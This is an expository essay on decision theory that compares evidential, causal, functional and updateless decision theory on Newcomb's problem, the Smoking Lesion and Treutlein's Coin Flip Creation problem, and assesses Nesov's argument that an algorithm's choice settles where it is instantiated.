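# Does choosing a decision algorithm also choose where it runs? Updateless decision theory and the Coin Flip Creation problem

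## Newcomb's problem and the decision theories in dispute

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Competing rules nearly always lead to the same act in everyday choices, but they can lead to different acts when some fact about the world is correlated with the agent's choice but not caused by it. The best-known case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Updateless decision theory (UDT), one of the newer rules, grew out of discussions in 2009 on LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality. An agent that follows UDT regards itself as an algorithm that may be running in several places, and picks whatever does best across all of them. Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to the forum, has further concluded that the algorithm's choice can also determine which places it runs in. His test case is Coin Flip Creation,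 a problem related to Newcomb's in which a coin flip determines both what kind of chooser the agent is and whether a box contains a fortune.

### Newcomb's problem

An agent stands in front of two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Earlier, Omega, the forum's stock name for a reliable and truthful being who sets up such problems, predicted what the agent would do. Omega put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. It has since gone away. The agent knows all of this, and that Omega's predictions are right 99% of the time.

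| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, the agent gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. But almost everyone who takes both leaves with $1,000, while almost everyone who takes one leaves with $1,000,000. Philosophers disagree about which of these facts should guide the choice. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, 31% of respondents favoured taking two boxes and 21% favoured taking one. Most of the rest were undecided or did not know the problem well enough to answer.

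### Evidential and causal decision theory

All the rules in dispute maximise expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. They differ in which probabilities the agent uses when it supposes that it performs an act. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) write the rules in a common notation in *Functional Decision Theory*. V is the value of the outcome, E is the expectation under the agent's own probabilities, x is what the agent has observed, and a is an act.

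Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that would be the best news. The agent treats "I did a" like any other piece of evidence and conditions on it:

> EDT: choose the a with the highest E(V | Obs = x, Act = a)

In Newcomb's problem the agent has nothing relevant to observe, so x drops out. Learning that it had one-boxed would make the agent 99% confident of a full box, and learning that it had two-boxed would make it 99% confident of an empty one:

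> One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
>
> Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So the EDT agent one-boxes. It would do the same with any predictor more than 50.05% accurate, since the two sums are equal at that accuracy. The formula is undefined for an act of probability zero, so an agent certain that it will two-box cannot evaluate one-boxing. The sums above apply only to an agent that gives both acts some chance.

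Causal decision theorists object that good news is not the same thing as a good effect. On causal decision theory (CDT) the agent counts only what its act would bring about:

> CDT: choose the a with the highest E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

The "do" operator comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows running from causes to effects. To evaluate do(Act = one-box), the agent sets the act by hand, recalculates everything downstream of it, and leaves the rest of the graph alone. Omega's prediction is not downstream of the act. Both flow from the agent's disposition, and the intervention cuts the act loose from that disposition. The chance that the box is full is then some fixed number p, the same for both options:

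> One box: p × $1,000,000
>
> Two boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing for any value of p. Omega can follow this reasoning too, so the CDT agent usually finds the opaque box empty.

Causal decision theorists know that they end up poorer, and they usually answer that Omega has set out to reward irrational people. The essay *On Functional Decision Theory* gives this answer for a version of the problem in which both boxes are transparent. It argues that two-boxing is rational there because it guarantees $1,000 more, even though nearly everyone who irrationally takes one box leaves with a million. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that Omega pays for a predicted act, regardless of how the agent arrives at it, and that every agent is able to take one box. They grant that a predictor could instead reward any decision rule, such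 as picking whichever act comes first in the alphabet, and that this would be no argument for the rule. They also point out that "two-boxing is better in either column" is not independent support for CDT, because it already assumes that one may vary the act while holding the prediction fixed. That last point seems right, but it does not refute the two-boxer, who thinks one should hold the prediction fixed because it lies in the past.

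### Functional decision theory and logical dependence

Functional decision theory (FDT) is Yudkowsky and Soares's own proposal. An FDT agent also imagines interventions on a graph, but it intervenes on a different thing. Where a CDT agent asks what would follow if its body did a, an FDT agent asks what would follow if its decision procedure had a as its output:

> FDT: choose the a with the highest E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

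P stands for the agent's probabilities and G for a graph of what depends on what. FDT(P, G, x) stands for the output of the same procedure that is making the choice. This self-reference is harmless because the agent can reason about a variable that represents its output before knowing what the output is.

The graph G has to include more than causal links. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe that both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Neither display causes the other, but it makes no sense to imagine the answer changing on only one of them, because both compute the same sum. They call this "subjunctive dependence" and treat causal dependence as a special case. The kind that matters for Newcomb's problem is logical dependence, which is the relation between an algorithm's output and the facts that would differ if that output differed, even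 without a causal path between them. Correlation alone is not enough. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, replacing the one in Paris with a green one would leave the one in Tokyo pink.

Omega makes its prediction by modelling how the agent decides, so the prediction depends logically on what the agent's procedure outputs. An FDT agent therefore reasons that the box would be 99% likely to be full if its procedure output "one-box", and 99% likely to be empty if it output "two-box". The expected payoffs are $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, the same as for EDT. However, an EDT agent considers everything correlated with its act, while an FDT agent considers only what depends on its procedure's output.

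An FDT agent that has followed this argument is almost sure that the box is full, but it still leaves the other $1,000. If it took both boxes, its procedure would output "two-box", and Omega, which modelled that procedure, would almost certainly have left the box empty. This reasoning doesn't require a signal to travel back in time.

The theory has an unsolved problem, which those who proposed it acknowledge. A deterministic procedure has exactly one output on a given input. Supposing that it has another is mathematically false, like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is 3159, and there is no agreed method for working out what else would then be true. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and that searches for proofs of what each act would lead to. With enough time to search, it proves that taking the $10 would get it nothing, and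 takes the $5. The proof is valid because the agent does take the $5, so the statement "it takes the $10" is false, and a false statement implies anything. The difficulty is less apparent in Newcomb's problem because the description makes it plain which facts should vary with the output. In less tidy cases, people often disagree about which facts those are.

### Updateless decision theory: instances and policies

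Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. He asked the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm, S, and to treat the universe as a program that calls S at some points in its run. When S receives an input, it finds every point where the program calls it with that input, and returns the output that makes the whole run go best. Dai's reasoning also covers routines that are not exact copies of S. If another routine always gives the same output as S, then what S returns also determines what that routine returns and everything that follows from it.

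An instance of an algorithm is a place in a world where something runs the algorithm, simulates it or reasons about it accurately. An algorithm is instantiated in a world if it has at least one instance there. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's algorithm has two instances, the agent in front of the boxes and the process Omega used to make its prediction. The algorithm's single output determines both what the agent takes and what Omega predicts, and therefore whether the opaque box is filled.

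The prisoner's dilemma between twins makes the same point without a predictor. Two agents who know that they reason identically sit in separate rooms, and each may cooperate or defect. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A CDT agent defects, since it cannot affect its twin and defection pays $1,000 more either way. An agent that asks what their shared procedure should output compares only two results, $1,000,000 each or $1,000 each, and cooperates. Whether this seems natural depends a good deal on what one takes an agent to be. Demski and Garrabrant remark that someone who draws the boundary of "yourself" around one body will say that the agent controls only that body, while someone who draws it around the algorithm will say both.

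UDT has a further component, which is the one that gave it its name. A policy is a complete map from what the agent may observe to what it then does. EDT and CDT, as defined above, are rules for choosing an act: the agent looks, revises its probabilities, and picks the act that is best by the revised ones. A UDT agent chooses a policy by the probabilities it had before it looked, and only afterwards checks which entry of the policy applies:

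> UDT: choose the policy π with the highest Σ P(w) × U(w, π), summed over all worlds w

P(w) is the prior probability of world w, and U(w, π) is the utility of what happens in w if the algorithm follows π. The sum includes worlds that the agent's observations have since ruled out. For Newcomb's problem two worlds are enough, one in which Omega gets this prediction right (prior probability 0.99) and one in which it gets it wrong (0.01):

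> One-box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
>
> Two-box: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a more general form, the sum of M(f, E) × U(E) over possible histories E, where f is the policy and M(f, E) is the probability that E occurs if the algorithm follows f. Dai calls M the agent's "mathematical intuition". Finding the algorithm's instances and tracing what depends on them are both part of computing M. The simpler sum assumes that this has already been done, so that a world and a policy together determine what happens.

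In Newcomb's problem, the agent sees nothing that bears on the prediction before it chooses, so choosing a policy is equivalent to choosing an act. The two choices differ in *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009). Omega appears and tells the agent that it tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks the agent for $100. Had the coin come up heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay after tails. The agent has never heard of this game before and will never meet Omega again.

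An agent that updates on what it has learned puts the probability of tails at 1. Paying then costs $100 and brings in nothing, so it refuses, and this is how both EDT and CDT agents behave. Evaluated as a policy, by the prior, paying looks quite different:

> Pay after tails: 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950
>
> Refuse after tails: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $0 = $0

The UDT agent hands over the $100. It accepts that the coin came up tails, but calculates expected utility with the probabilities it assigned before learning this. Nesov stipulated that the coin is deterministic and lands the same way in practically every branch of a quantum multiverse, so the agent cannot justify paying by pointing to a copy of itself that gets the reward in another branch. He left open whether giving up the money counts as winning.

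The case is awkward for the older theories because their followers would often have agreed to pay if asked earlier. According to the LessWrong wiki's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* (2025), an EDT agent that doesn't yet know how the coin fell would commit to paying. A CDT agent would commit only before Omega takes the scan or copy on which it bases its prediction, because a later commitment can't affect the prediction. A UDT agent doesn't need to commit, because it always does what it would have committed to.

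The best policy therefore depends heavily on the prior. A commenter under Nesov's post invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would have refused to pay Omega. If an agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega with its coin otherwise, paying is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and refusing is worth p × $10,000, so paying is better only if p is below about one third. The usual reply is that someone who has just met Omega has no comparable reason to believe in No-mega. That is a fair point about what to believe, but it fits a little awkwardly with a theory whose agents are supposed to choose by the prior they held before they met anyone.

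Dai's first version of the theory chose an output for the current input, without updating, rather than a whole policy. He found that such an agent may fail to coordinate with itself. In an example from the wiki entry, someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result, and offers it $10 or $20, but pays nothing if the agent would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. An agent that considers only its current output may expect that it would choose $10 in the other case, which makes $10 the right choice in this case too. Dai's revision, UDT 1.1, compares complete policies and so picks the best one, which is to take $20 either way. The formula with π above is for this revised version.

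FDT and UDT are closely related. Like the UDT agent, the FDT agent does not revise its probabilities when it makes an observation. Instead, it changes which output it intervenes on, and Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer to formulate FDT over policies. The two theories still differ in how to suppose that the algorithm outputs something. FDT, as written above, needs a graph and an intervention, whereas Dai hoped for something closer to EDT, in which the agent conditions on its output under uncertainty about logical facts. Neither approach is complete. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) tried to formalise UDT both with graphs and with proofs, and concluded that no fully satisfactory account of these logical suppositions existed.

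### The Smoking Lesion

In all the cases so far, something models the agent or shares its way of reasoning. In a medical Newcomb problem, a common cause, such as a gene, links the act to the outcome, and there is no predictor. In the standard example, the Smoking Lesion, smoking does not cause cancer. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer. Among people without the lesion, 1% get the cancer. The agent cannot tell whether it has the lesion. It values smoking at $1,000 and escaping cancer at $1,000,000.

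The payoffs match those of Newcomb's problem, with smoking in place of two-boxing and good health in place of a full box. On the usual analysis, an EDT agent refrains, because if nearly all smokers have the lesion and nearly all abstainers lack it, the expected payoff is about $990,000 given that the agent refrains and about $11,000 given that it smokes. A CDT agent smokes, because smoking has no effect on the lesion and adds $1,000 either way. An FDT agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem but smokes here, because nothing that models its decision procedure causes the cancer, so the probability of cancer is the same whatever the procedure outputs. People usually say that a UDT agent smokes too, treating the lesion as a fixed feature of each world and smoking as adding $1,000 in all of them.

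## The Coin Flip Creation problem and the evidential case for taking one box

Most people on LessWrong who have discussed the Smoking Lesion count it against EDT, because the evidential agent gives up the pleasure of smoking to avoid a disease that smoking does not cause. Johannes Treutlein (2017), in *Did EDT get it right all along?*, argued that the evidential answer is right in medical Newcomb problems generally. To support this, he constructed a problem with the causal structure of the Smoking Lesion and the boxes of Newcomb's problem, hoping that one-boxing would appeal even to people who would smoke in the Smoking Lesion.

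### The problem

The agent faces the usual two boxes, and Omega tells it that Omega created it and flipped a coin that same day. If the coin came up heads, Omega made the agent so that it would one-box when presented with this problem, and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If the coin came up tails, Omega made the agent so that it would two-box, and left the opaque box empty. The agent does not know how the coin fell and must decide whether to take one box or both.

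| | Heads: opaque box full | Tails: opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | cannot happen |
| Take both boxes | cannot happen | $1,000 |

Omega is still an excellent predictor, but here it uses the coin, not a prediction, to decide whether to fill the box. The coin is therefore a common cause of the act and the money, just as the lesion is of smoking and cancer.

Treutlein deliberately leaves open how Omega ensured the decision. Omega may have written EDT or CDT into the agent's source code, so that the agent decides by reasoning that Omega chose. Or it may have added one hard-coded rule to an otherwise ordinary human brain, in which case the agent may reason as well as anyone and then follow the rule regardless.

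Treutlein specified that the coin affects the decision itself because in the Smoking Lesion it is often unclear how the lesion causes people to smoke. It most likely does so through their desires, in which case an agent that notices a craving already has evidence that it has the lesion. Whether it then smokes tells it nothing more about its health, so even an EDT agent can smoke. This is the tickle defence, for which Treutlein cites the philosopher Ellery Eells. It doesn't apply to Coin Flip Creation, where there is no craving to notice. The problem also improves on its immediate forerunner, Caspar Oesterheld's Two-Boxing Gene, which did not explain why the gene and the choice were correlated.

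### The evidential calculation

An EDT agent asks what it would learn from each act. If the construction never fails, every one-boxer was built after heads and every two-boxer after tails:

> One box: 1 × $1,000,000 = $1,000,000
>
> Two boxes: 1 × $1,000 = $1,000

The correlation does not have to be perfect. Suppose the act matches the coin with probability p, whichever way the coin falls. The coin is fair, so by Bayes' rule the probability of heads given one-boxing is 0.5p / (0.5p + 0.5(1 − p)), which is simply p. The probability of tails given two-boxing is also p:

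> One box: p × $1,000,000
>
> Two boxes: (1 − p) × $1,001,000 + p × $1,000 = $1,001,000 − p × $1,000,000

One-boxing is better when p is above 0.5005, the same threshold as for a fallible predictor in Newcomb's problem. At p = 0.51, one-boxing has an expected value of $510,000 and two-boxing has an expected value of $491,000. At p = 0.5, the act carries no information about the coin, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more because of the money in the transparent box.

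The calculation for the perfect case doesn't depend on the coin being fair. If the coin came up heads only once in a million flips, the agent would start out almost sure that it would two-box. But conditional on one-boxing, it would still be certain of getting the million, so EDT would still recommend one-boxing. The agent's one-boxing doesn't make heads more frequent. With a fair coin and perfect construction, the average payoff before the flip is $500,500, and no decision theory can raise it. Treutlein accepts this, and describes the one-boxer as discovering that the coin must have come up heads. He claims that an agent who has to act without yet knowing how the coin fell should choose the action associated with getting the million.

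A CDT agent two-boxes, for the same reason as in Newcomb's problem. Treutlein thought the logical theories would fail here too, and gave timeless decision theory (TDT) as his example. TDT, Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT, also relies on logical dependence. The coin neither is nor models a decision algorithm, so the contents of the box don't depend logically on what the agent outputs, and TDT two-boxes. If Omega's construction is reliable, anyone who successfully follows the advice of CDT or TDT leaves with $1,000.

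This gave Treutlein the case he wanted, in which EDT does well while causal and logical theories both do badly. A commenter objected that Treutlein declares one-boxing to be the winning act and then credits the theory that recommends it, when a two-boxer could declare the opposite and reject EDT by the same method. The objection is fair. Two-boxers say that one-boxers are rich here because the coin came up heads, and that the theory deserves no credit, so the payoffs alone won't persuade them.

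### Possible and impossible histories

Treutlein offers a further argument in his replies to comments. A CDT agent evaluates two-boxing by holding the contents of the box fixed and varying the act. If the box is full, two-boxing is worth $1,001,000. But in the problem as stated, nobody receives $1,001,000, because nobody whom Omega built after heads takes both boxes. The causal argument that two-boxing is better "either way" thus relies on two combinations of act and coin result that cannot occur. An EDT agent compares only complete histories that are consistent with the description.

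He said himself that this was probably a weak point, and it applies only if Omega's construction never fails, since only then are the two missing combinations impossible. At p = 0.99, one agent in a hundred acts against its build, and some of those agents get $1,001,000. EDT still recommends one-boxing there, as it does for any p above 0.5005, so the impossibility of the other outcomes can't be what justifies its recommendation in general.

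A related complaint applies to the imperfect case. A CDT agent at p = 0.99 agrees that one-boxers have a 99% chance of a full box and two-boxers a 1% chance, but when it chooses, it assigns the full box the same probability for both acts. The post *Are causal decision theorists trying to outsmart conditional probabilities?* (2017) asks whether such agents are trying to make better predictions than their own conditional probabilities. The causal theorist would say no. On the causal view, those probabilities are good predictions of what a one-boxer will find, and an outsider betting on the contents should use them, but a good prediction about people who do something is not automatically a reason to do it. This is the same disagreement as in Newcomb's problem, and removing the predictor has not settled it.

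Treutlein mentions that a 2014 book by the philosopher Arif Ahmed contains a somewhat similar thought experiment, without saying which. The closest match is Betting on the Past, which Ahmed, in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, uses against CDT, and which also opens his paper *Causal Decision Theory is false*. Someone has written a proposition P on a slip of paper and offers the agent a choice of two bets on it:

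| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | win $10 | lose $1 |
| Bet 2 | win $1 | lose $10 |

P is the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause the agent now to take Bet 2. The agent can't affect the past, and Bet 1 is $9 better in either column, so by causal reasoning it should take Bet 1. But then P is false and it loses $1. If it had taken Bet 2 in a deterministic world, P would have been true and it would have won $1. Here too, half of the outcomes in the table cannot occur. The case relies only on the ordinary assumption that earlier events determine what people do, and involves no Omega or unusual birth.

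In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that the case needs repair. As worded, P arguably means little more than that the agent will take Bet 2 and not by chance. The agent can make that false by taking Bet 1, so P is within its causal control and CDT recommends Bet 2 after all. CDT also recommends Bet 2 if the bookmaker settles the bets by watching what the agent does. For CDT and evidential decision theory to conflict, P has to be about the intrinsic state of the world in the distant past, say 10,000 years ago. Schwarz thinks this repaired version looks just like Newcomb's problem, with the ancient state of the world as the prediction. He leans towards the causal answer, though without strong intuitions.

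Coin Flip Creation does not need the repair, because the coin and the money are plainly distinct from the act, and nobody looks at the act before deciding what the box contains. This makes it the cleaner of the two cases, but it gives a philosopher who shares Schwarz's leaning no new reason to one-box.

### Version 2

Treutlein's Version 2 changes one detail. Omega flips the coin and builds the agent as before, but then simulates the finished agent and puts the million in the box only if the simulated agent one-boxes. The coin now affects the money only through the agent's decision.

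He expected a UDT agent to one-box in Version 2, even if it two-boxed in the original, because the simulation is an instance of its algorithm, as in Newcomb's problem. He found this curious. In both versions, heads goes with one-boxing and a full box, and tails goes with two-boxing and an empty one. Since the act and the payoff are equally correlated in both versions, he saw no good reason for the best act to differ.

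The versions do differ in what happens to an agent that acts against its build. If the simulation is accurate, it also catches the slip:

| | Original problem | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Built after heads, takes one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Built after tails, takes both boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Built after tails, slips and takes one box | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Built after heads, slips and takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

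When the construction is perfect, the last two rows are empty and everyone gets the same payoff in both versions. If the construction fails one time in a hundred, the act and the contents of the box are 99% correlated in the original and perfectly correlated in Version 2. The correlations become equal again if the simulation also errs one time in a hundred. The unlucky one-boxers in the original would then be agents who acted against their design, while those in Version 2 would be agents whom Omega simulated badly.

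EDT recommends the same act in both versions because its recommendation depends only on how often a full box accompanies each act. An FDT agent considers what depends on its output. In the last two rows of the table, the contents depend on that output in Version 2 but not in the original. To someone who already thinks this difference matters, Treutlein's argument assumes its conclusion. It is like insisting that the two calculators' colours and their answers must be treated alike because both happen to match.

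I would not dismiss the argument on that account, since it does identify a cost.

For perfectly built agents, the logical theorist gives opposite advice in two situations that differ only in what would have happened to agents who never exist. Every agent takes the same boxes and receives the same money in both situations.

### "But I don't have a choice"

Many people respond to Coin Flip Creation by saying that if someone else wrote their source code, they never had a choice. Treutlein replies that everyone is always in this position, because physics determines what people decide just as it determines what a program outputs. The act is just as determined in Newcomb's problem, where the prediction has already been made and the agent will fulfil it. Knowing that a decision is predetermined doesn't help an agent make it. Even an agent that knew every line of its own program would need to leave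 its output open while it deliberated, or it could not compare its options. It may therefore assume that it has a choice until it decides and learns which option was predetermined.

This answers the worry about determinism, taken on its own. *Chocolate ice cream after all* makes a similar point with a student whose teacher has already written down marks based on a prediction of how the student will do. A fatalist stops studying because the marks are fixed. If the teacher predicts better than chance, fatalists can expect worse marks than students who keep working. So a fixed outcome doesn't make deliberation pointless, and someone who accepts Newcomb's problem as a real choice can't reject Coin Flip Creation merely because the act is predetermined.

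But the student's mark depends on what sort of student the teacher had to predict. Suppose instead that the teacher flipped a coin, wrote down a good or bad mark accordingly, and then made the student diligent or lazy to match. Studying would still be a sign of a good mark, and the student's behaviour would be no more determined than before, but the mark would no longer depend on that behaviour. *No, EDT did not get it right all along* (2022) raises this objection to Treutlein's reply. In Newcomb's problem the act is predetermined, but the decision still influences the outcome because Omega may have simulated the procedure that produces the act. In Coin Flip Creation the coin determines both the act and the outcome. The post concludes that Coin Flip Creation is not a decision problem at all, but that is a stronger claim and needs its own argument.

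A commenter on the original post gives a pair of cases that separate the two ideas. In both, Omega examined the agent ten years ago and the boxes have only just appeared. In the first, Omega worked out what the agent would then have done in the standard Newcomb's problem. In the second, it worked out what the agent would have done in this delayed version. The agent's act is equally determined in both cases, but the commenter, who favours logical dependence, would two-box in the first, where the prediction concerned a different problem, and one-box in the second.

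Treutlein's deeper reply is to deny that influence deserves this special status. He says that the future is as fixed as the past, so an agent who supposes that it can affect the future is already supposing something that determinism rules out. Supposing that it can also affect the past might be no worse. The commenter replied that a thermostat, which reads a sensor and switches on a heater, influences the future even though it is entirely deterministic. The influence also runs in only one direction, because switching the heater on by hand does not change what the thermostat was doing, except later, when the sensor warms up. Treutlein conceded the point about the thermostat but still objected that CDT pairs acts with states of the world in which the agent would not perform them.

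His reply from determinism therefore answers one objection to one-boxing but gives no reason to one-box. An agent can have as much of a choice in the Coin Flip Creation problem as in Newcomb's problem and still doubt that the choice has anything to do with whether the box contains the million.

### Treutlein's own doubts

Treutlein was not very confident in his analysis and asked readers to correct it. He admitted that the situation hardly looks like a decision problem from the outside, since an impartial observer would just see Omega forcing the agent to pick one option or the other. He also granted that the case has no direct bearing on which decision theory to program into an AI, because nobody would flip a coin before creating one. He thought it did show that, from the inside, the evidence in one's own acts can help one achieve one's goals. These remarks are harder to reconcile than he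 suggests. The observer sees the same coin, agent and money, but would not say that the agent's reasoning had helped it get the million, unless Omega had installed that reasoning to make the agent take one box.

He also did not claim that the problem answers every objection to EDT. In evidential blackmail, for example, someone extracts money from an EDT agent by giving it compromising information. He attributed this weakness to the agent's updating on its observations, and left it for later.

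His main uncertainty was about UDT. He quotes a LessWrong contributor, AlephNeil, on the Smoking Lesion. On AlephNeil's reading, the lesion has partly written the agent's source code before the agent has any control over it, and UDT discards the correlation between the lesion and the act before deciding what code to write. The same reasoning would make UDT two-box in the coin problem, which Treutlein thought was a mistake. If an agent rewrites its own code, something physical determined that rewriting too, so it can also be correlated with a coin. Updatelessness itself seemed to him to make no difference, because the agent had no earlier decision to make, and before the flip there was only an even chance of either kind of agent.

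Treutlein also saw a way for UDT to reach the opposite answer. A UDT agent might reason that one-boxing makes UDT a decision theory that Omega would never install after tails. Tails worlds containing UDT agents would then be impossible, so the agent could only be in a world with a full box. Nesov defended an answer of this kind in the comments. Treutlein was wary of it because he could find no difference between how the coin produces two-boxing and how the gene produces smoking. He asked why UDT, if it one-boxes for this reason, does not also refrain from smoking.

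## The argument that an algorithm's choice settles which world it runs in

In his comment on Treutlein's post, Nesov derived the one-boxing answer from a general account of what an updateless agent is. He also classed Coin Flip Creation as an anthropic problem, one that depends on whether and where the agent exists, and admitted that UDT is underspecified for such problems. *SUDT*, which presents a toy version of UDT for anthropic problems, also acknowledges this, but holds that UDT gives the obviously correct answer to many of them.

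### The argument step by step

Nesov wrote in loose paragraphs, but his reasoning breaks down into seven steps:

1. An agent is an abstract process. It runs according to its program, belongs to no particular world, and covers every possible history.
2. A world can "incarnate" part of this process, either by running the program on particular observations or by containing something that reasons about the program. The process then controls certain events in that world.
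3. The agent decides in three phases. It identifies the events it controls, compares the possible strategies and selects one, and then performs the act that the strategy prescribes for what it has observed.
4. What the agent thinks or does while selecting and acting can make it impossible for a world to incarnate it. Selecting and acting can therefore change which events the agent controls.
5. In Coin Flip Creation, the heads world and the tails world present the same decision. They differ in who is there to make it, because Omega admits only an agent whose act matches the coin.
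6. An agent that one-boxes therefore has an instance only in the heads world, and an agent that two-boxes has one only in the tails world.
7. The heads world is the better one for the agent to be in, so it should one-box.

Nesov remarks that nobody can disrupt the abstract process by dropping an anvil on its head. An anvil can destroy a robot that runs the program, but it doesn't change what the program outputs on a given input. Something incarnates the process if it contains an instance of it, in the sense used so far, and the instance can be partial. Soares, in *notes on can you control the past*, imagines Omega's little sister Omicron, who can't foresee what someone will draw but easily works out whether that person will one-box. Omicron's head may well contain an instance of the part of the person that decides about boxes, but it contains no instance of the whole person, with all their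 memories and sensations.

The description of a decision problem usually completes the agent's first phase, as in Newcomb's problem, so the agent only has to compare its options. Nesov's complication is that where the agent has instances may depend on what it does later. Suppose a predictor simulates the agent but stops after an hour. An agent that needs two hours gives no answer in the simulation, so it loses its influence over what the predictor does. An agent can also lose influence over a predictor who reasons about it without running it. If the agent works out what the predictor will conclude and then does the opposite, no conclusion the predictor reaches about it can be correct.

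Nesov inferred that an agent should sometimes decide how to think, and he read the Agent Simulates Predictor problem this way. In Coin Flip Creation, the agent only has to decide how to act, because its act alone determines where it can be. An agent whose choice wouldn't match the coin's result never reaches the boxes in that world, because Omega arranges the initial conditions so that a different agent is in control there. Nesov calls the first agent "eliminated", although Omega doesn't destroy anyone. He also assumed that the agent can't randomise, or that Omega punishes it for doing so, because an agent that tossed its own coin would match neither result reliably.

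In the notation used earlier for UDT, the point concerns a factor that most problems allow one to leave out. For an agent that cares only about what its own instances receive, the value of a policy π is

> Σ P(w) × I(w, π) × (payoff to the agent in w under π)

where I(w, π) is 1 if an algorithm following π has an instance in w that stands before the boxes, and 0 if it has none. In Newcomb's problem I is 1 in every world, so it drops out. In Coin Flip Creation, one-boxing makes it 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and two-boxing does the reverse. P(heads) stays at one half throughout. The agent has no power over the coin on this account, and Nesov's claim is only that its choice determines which side of the coin it can be on.

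### Treutlein's summary and Nesov's correction

Treutlein found this reasoning plausible and asked whether it meant that, by choosing a decision algorithm, one also chooses where that algorithm is instantiated. Nesov replied that he was talking about how the instances of an already written algorithm depend on its own choices, not about a programmer choosing one algorithm over another.

The difference matters because the only programmer in Coin Flip Creation is Omega, who flips a coin to decide what code to write. If a human programmer could choose the agent's code, the coin would no longer determine it, and this would be a different problem. Treutlein's wording is also open to the objection that nobody can choose their own algorithm. Nesov's version doesn't require this, because the agent runs the program it has, and that program chooses an output by comparing options.

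Nesov then described the influence "less mysteriously" as a step inside the algorithm. The algorithm works out something one could call "how my decisions influence outcomes", then performs further computations on the result. On this description, nothing affects the past coin flip or moves an agent from one world to another. Soares is similarly cautious, denying that he can personally control the past. He thinks his decision procedure can control the future ahead of each of its instantiations.

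This correction removes much of the strangeness, but it also weakens the claim. Every decision algorithm that compares options works out what depends on its choice. A CDT agent does this too, and finds that the contents of the box don't depend on it. So we can't conclude that Nesov's agent computes its influence correctly just because it computes it in a certain way. The argument for computing it his way has to rest on the claim that an agent acting against the coin would not be there. Anyone who thinks the same agent would still be there, but with its action forced, will reject that claim.

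### What egoistic and altruistic agents should do

Nesov gave no figures, but they follow from the problem's payoffs. An egoistic agent values only what its own instances receive. An altruistic agent gives equal weight to what each player receives, so it also counts the money that goes to the agent in the other world.

| | Heads world (probability 0.5) | Tails world (probability 0.5) | Value to an egoistic agent | Value to an altruistic agent |
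|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent one-boxes | The agent gets $1,000,000 | Another agent gets $1,000 | $500,000 | $500,500 |
| The agent two-boxes | Another agent gets $1,000,000 | The agent gets $1,000 | $500 | $500,500 |

The egoistic agent one-boxes. The altruistic agent is indifferent because the two rows contain the same sums of money, and the choice affects only who receives each sum.

Nesov himself said only that the one-box world seems "a bit better", and his reason was not purely selfish. The agent in the other world has a different decision theory, "possibly a crazier one", and might put the money to worse use. One can capture this with a number k, the value to the agent of a dollar in its counterpart's hands:

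> One box: 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × k × $1,000
>
> Two boxes: 0.5 × $1,000 + 0.5 × k × $1,000,000
>
> Difference: (1 − k) × $499,500

The egoist has k = 0 and the altruist k = 1. One-boxing is better for any k below 1, though at k = 0.99 the advantage falls to $4,995. If the agent thinks its counterpart would use the money better than it would, k is above 1 and the agent should take both boxes. One-boxing is therefore better only if the agent prefers to have the money itself, whether from self-interest or from a low opinion of the other agent.

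Treutlein had considered a similar split in a many-worlds version of the problem, in which Omega uses a quantum coin and half of the resulting worlds are heads worlds. He distinguished "copy-egoists", who care only about themselves, from "copy-altruists", who care about all their copies. A copy-egoist that follows EDT still one-boxes, since doing so reveals that it is in a heads world. A copy-altruist that follows EDT is indifferent, because half of the copies end up in heads worlds and half in tails worlds whatever it does. Like Nesov, Treutlein thought that in practice a copy-altruist might care somewhat less about copies with altered decision algorithms, since they would use their resources less effectively. He presumed that a copy-egoist that follows UDT would two-box.

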